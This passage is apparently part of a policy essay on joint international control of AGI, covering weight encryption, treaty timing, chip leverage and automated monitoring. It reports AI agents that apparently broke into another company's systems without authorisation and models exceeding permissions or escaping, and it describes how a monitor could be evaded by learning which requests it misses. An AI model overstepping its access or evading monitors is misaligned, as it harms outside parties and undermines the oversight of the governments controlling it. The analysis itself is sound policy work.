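The encryption could also fail. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. The attack could affect homomorphic encryption, one of the proposed ways to lock model weights, because most forms of it rely on lattices. Shamir's method of splitting a key does not use lattices.

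*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (NPR, 2026) reports that researchers who reviewed the attack called it completely impractical, because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. A group of cryptographers still advised combining encryption methods with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken method quickly. An AGI project could replace the encryption on its own copies of the weights, but not on a copy that a thief already had. The model would probably be obsolete by the time the thief could decrypt it, though.

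### Two years for a treaty

Intelsat's founders signed their first agreements only two years after Congress passed the satellite law, but replacing these with permanent ones took another four years. ITER's treaty took from 2003 until 2006, counting from when the United States rejoined the project.

Mozilla's estimates, which Tom's Hardware reports, show how much AI could change in that time. By September 2026 the best closed models could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 8 to 12 hours, and the length of task they could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. If the trend continued, it would grow about 21 times in two years (4.4 doublings). Governments that started negotiating over a system able to do a day's work would then sign a treaty two years later over one able to do four to six weeks' work. Over four years the increase would be more than 400 times, although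 a trend extended that far deserves little weight.

A treaty can allow for changes in technology if it sets out how to make decisions and leaves the technical details open. Intelsat's founders signed before they had chosen the type of satellite for their global system. MacAskill's draft treaty lets the members change the limit on training runs as AI improves. Forethought attributes Intelsat's speed to American urgency, a small number of negotiators and the decision to put off the hardest questions, and all three would be possible again.

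A crisis might also make governments act faster. Hatz cites a study by Zaidi and Dafoe of 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. But the most ambitious of these, international control of atomic energy, still failed. The pace of AI is a serious objection to a comprehensive treaty, but a weaker one to interim terms among nine governments that already work closely together.

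### A lead that may grow

The United States gave up control of Intelsat fairly easily, partly because, as Forethought reports, all sides expected its lead to fade anyway. The Europeans could accept poor terms at first because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later.

AGI could reverse these expectations. If a model can do AI research, a host that controls it can use it to build a better one, so the host's lead may grow. Suppose the partners' money, chips and goodwill are worth 30 units a year to the host, and seizing the project would be worth 10 in the first year. The host never has a reason to seize it if that gain halves every year, but if the gain doubles, it reaches 40 in the third year, and the host would do better alone.

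MacAskill's plan allows the permanent terms to be postponed until as late as five years after AGI. Waiting that long would then hurt the allies, who might have little left to bargain with. They would do better to settle the permanent voting rules before AGI, or to set an earlier date for revising them. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control if it expects its dominance to grow.

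The United States would also share much more than it did in NATO, where it shared only a small part of its arsenal. MacAskill's plan would put all of the country's most advanced AI training under the project's rules, so an allied veto could affect the whole American effort. In that respect his plan is closer to the Quebec Agreement than to NATO's nuclear sharing.

So far the evidence does not show the leaders' advantage growing. The AI Security Institute found that open models lagged by six to ten months in hacking ability for most of 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026, as The Decoder reported. Mozilla estimated that open models were also improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months compared with 5.5. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, an implausible result that suggests neither trend should be extended very far.

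The fear of a growing lead therefore rests mostly on a forecast. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes an extreme case in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet. Leaders who don't expect a runaway lead have less reason to seize the project, but they could change their minds once they see what the model can do.

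A host can also shut its partners out without seizing anything. According to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic had to disable both. If this is right, an American president may already have the legal power to cut allies off from a model that runs on American computers. Putting half the data centres in other countries would help protect partners from this if those centres had their own working copies of the model.

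### An asset that acts

A bomb does nothing by itself, so the locks and guards around it protect it from people. But AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, and in August 2026 OpenAI reported that its own agents had probably broken into another company's systems without authorisation. Nine honest governments could therefore follow every procedure for unlocking a model and still lose control of it afterwards.

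Splitting the key between governments does nothing about a model that is already running. Kill switches and expiring licences are more useful, because they stop the computers regardless of who or what caused the problem. But the governments would first have to realise that something was wrong. If all nine governments asked the same model whether it was safe to continue, an error in its answer could mislead all of them, and nine keys might protect them little better than one. At least some of them would need advice that did not come from the project's own AI.

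The Persuasion article goes further and argues that governments should ban superintelligent systems because they would pursue their own aims, beyond any human control. That is a forecast about systems that do not exist, whereas the incidents of 2026 support the narrower claim that present systems sometimes exceed their permissions.

Joint control has mixed effects on the danger of a model escaping. Partners who distrust the host have a reason to look for such incidents and report them, whereas a company on its own might keep quiet. But if joint control means more data centres and more staff, a model has more ways to escape.

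### Companies own the models

The American government owned its atomic weapons, so it could offer to share them. Companies own today's leading models and almost all the chips that run them. A government that wanted to put AGI under joint control would first have to gain control of it at home.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Defense Production Act might let the US government in effect stop anyone else from training a leading model, without nationalising any company. The law lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, so the government could take most of the available computing power for one project. She adds that it is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

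Intelsat went ahead even though a privately owned company, COMSAT, managed it and outside contractors supplied it. But Congress had created COMSAT for the purpose, and the government controlled the only American rockets. An AGI project would hire companies that already had advanced models, customers and shareholders. They might join willingly to get larger training runs. If they disliked the terms, they could do the minimum the contract required and keep their best ideas to themselves.

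### Leverage over chips

The allies have one clear advantage over the Europeans who negotiated in 1964. According to Forethought, the United States did not depend on any ally for satellite technology then, but it currently cannot replace TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, or ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The allies could threaten to stop supplying the United States or to sell to China instead. They could also bar their citizens from working on American AI projects.

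MacAskill argues that these threats need not be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little and the United States would still control most decisions. This is plausible for getting a seat in the project but less so for keeping it, since by then the host would gain much more by breaking the agreement.

An embargo also takes time to take effect, because chips that a country already has keep working. Gomes cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips, and China about 15%. If the allies stopped deliveries, the American share would still grow, but more slowly. The United States could also build its own factories, or buy enough chips before it broke the agreement. Britain's share of the uranium gave it similar leverage, but only until it needed American aid in 1948.

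The allies could exert leverage much faster if the chips needed regular new licences, because a refusal would take effect within weeks. ASML and TSMC, or their governments, could make such licences a condition of supply, although American companies design most of the chips. The partners would also have to examine the locks closely enough to trust them. Hatz cites Ding's research on nuclear safety, which found that countries need a good deal of trust to share complicated protective technology, because each risks exposing its own secrets.

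More equal bargaining power would also have a drawback. The Europeans settled quickly in 1964 partly because they had little choice, and allies with more to offer might hold out for better terms while the technology advanced.

### Automated monitoring

Joint control of AI could improve on the nuclear arrangements most in monitoring. An American custodian in 1962 could watch one aircraft at a time, and Euratom's inspectors did not discover that a factory had sent uranium to the United States by mistake. A monitoring program could read every request to a model and report to nine governments at once. Forethought suggests that AI might make oversight good enough to prevent military use of the shared models. If that worked, it would deal with much of the problem of daily use.

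Even a good monitor would make many mistakes at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, and the model received a million a day, people would have to check a thousand false alarms every day. It would still be effective against repeated misuse. If it missed 5% of forbidden requests, and each miss was independent, the chance of it missing three in a row would be about 1 in 8,000.

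However, a host that studied the monitor could learn which requests it tended to miss and send only those. Each partner would therefore want to run its own monitor, built on a different model, so that the others might catch a request that one missed. The host would also have to let every partner's monitor read all its requests, including those from its armed forces and intelligence services.
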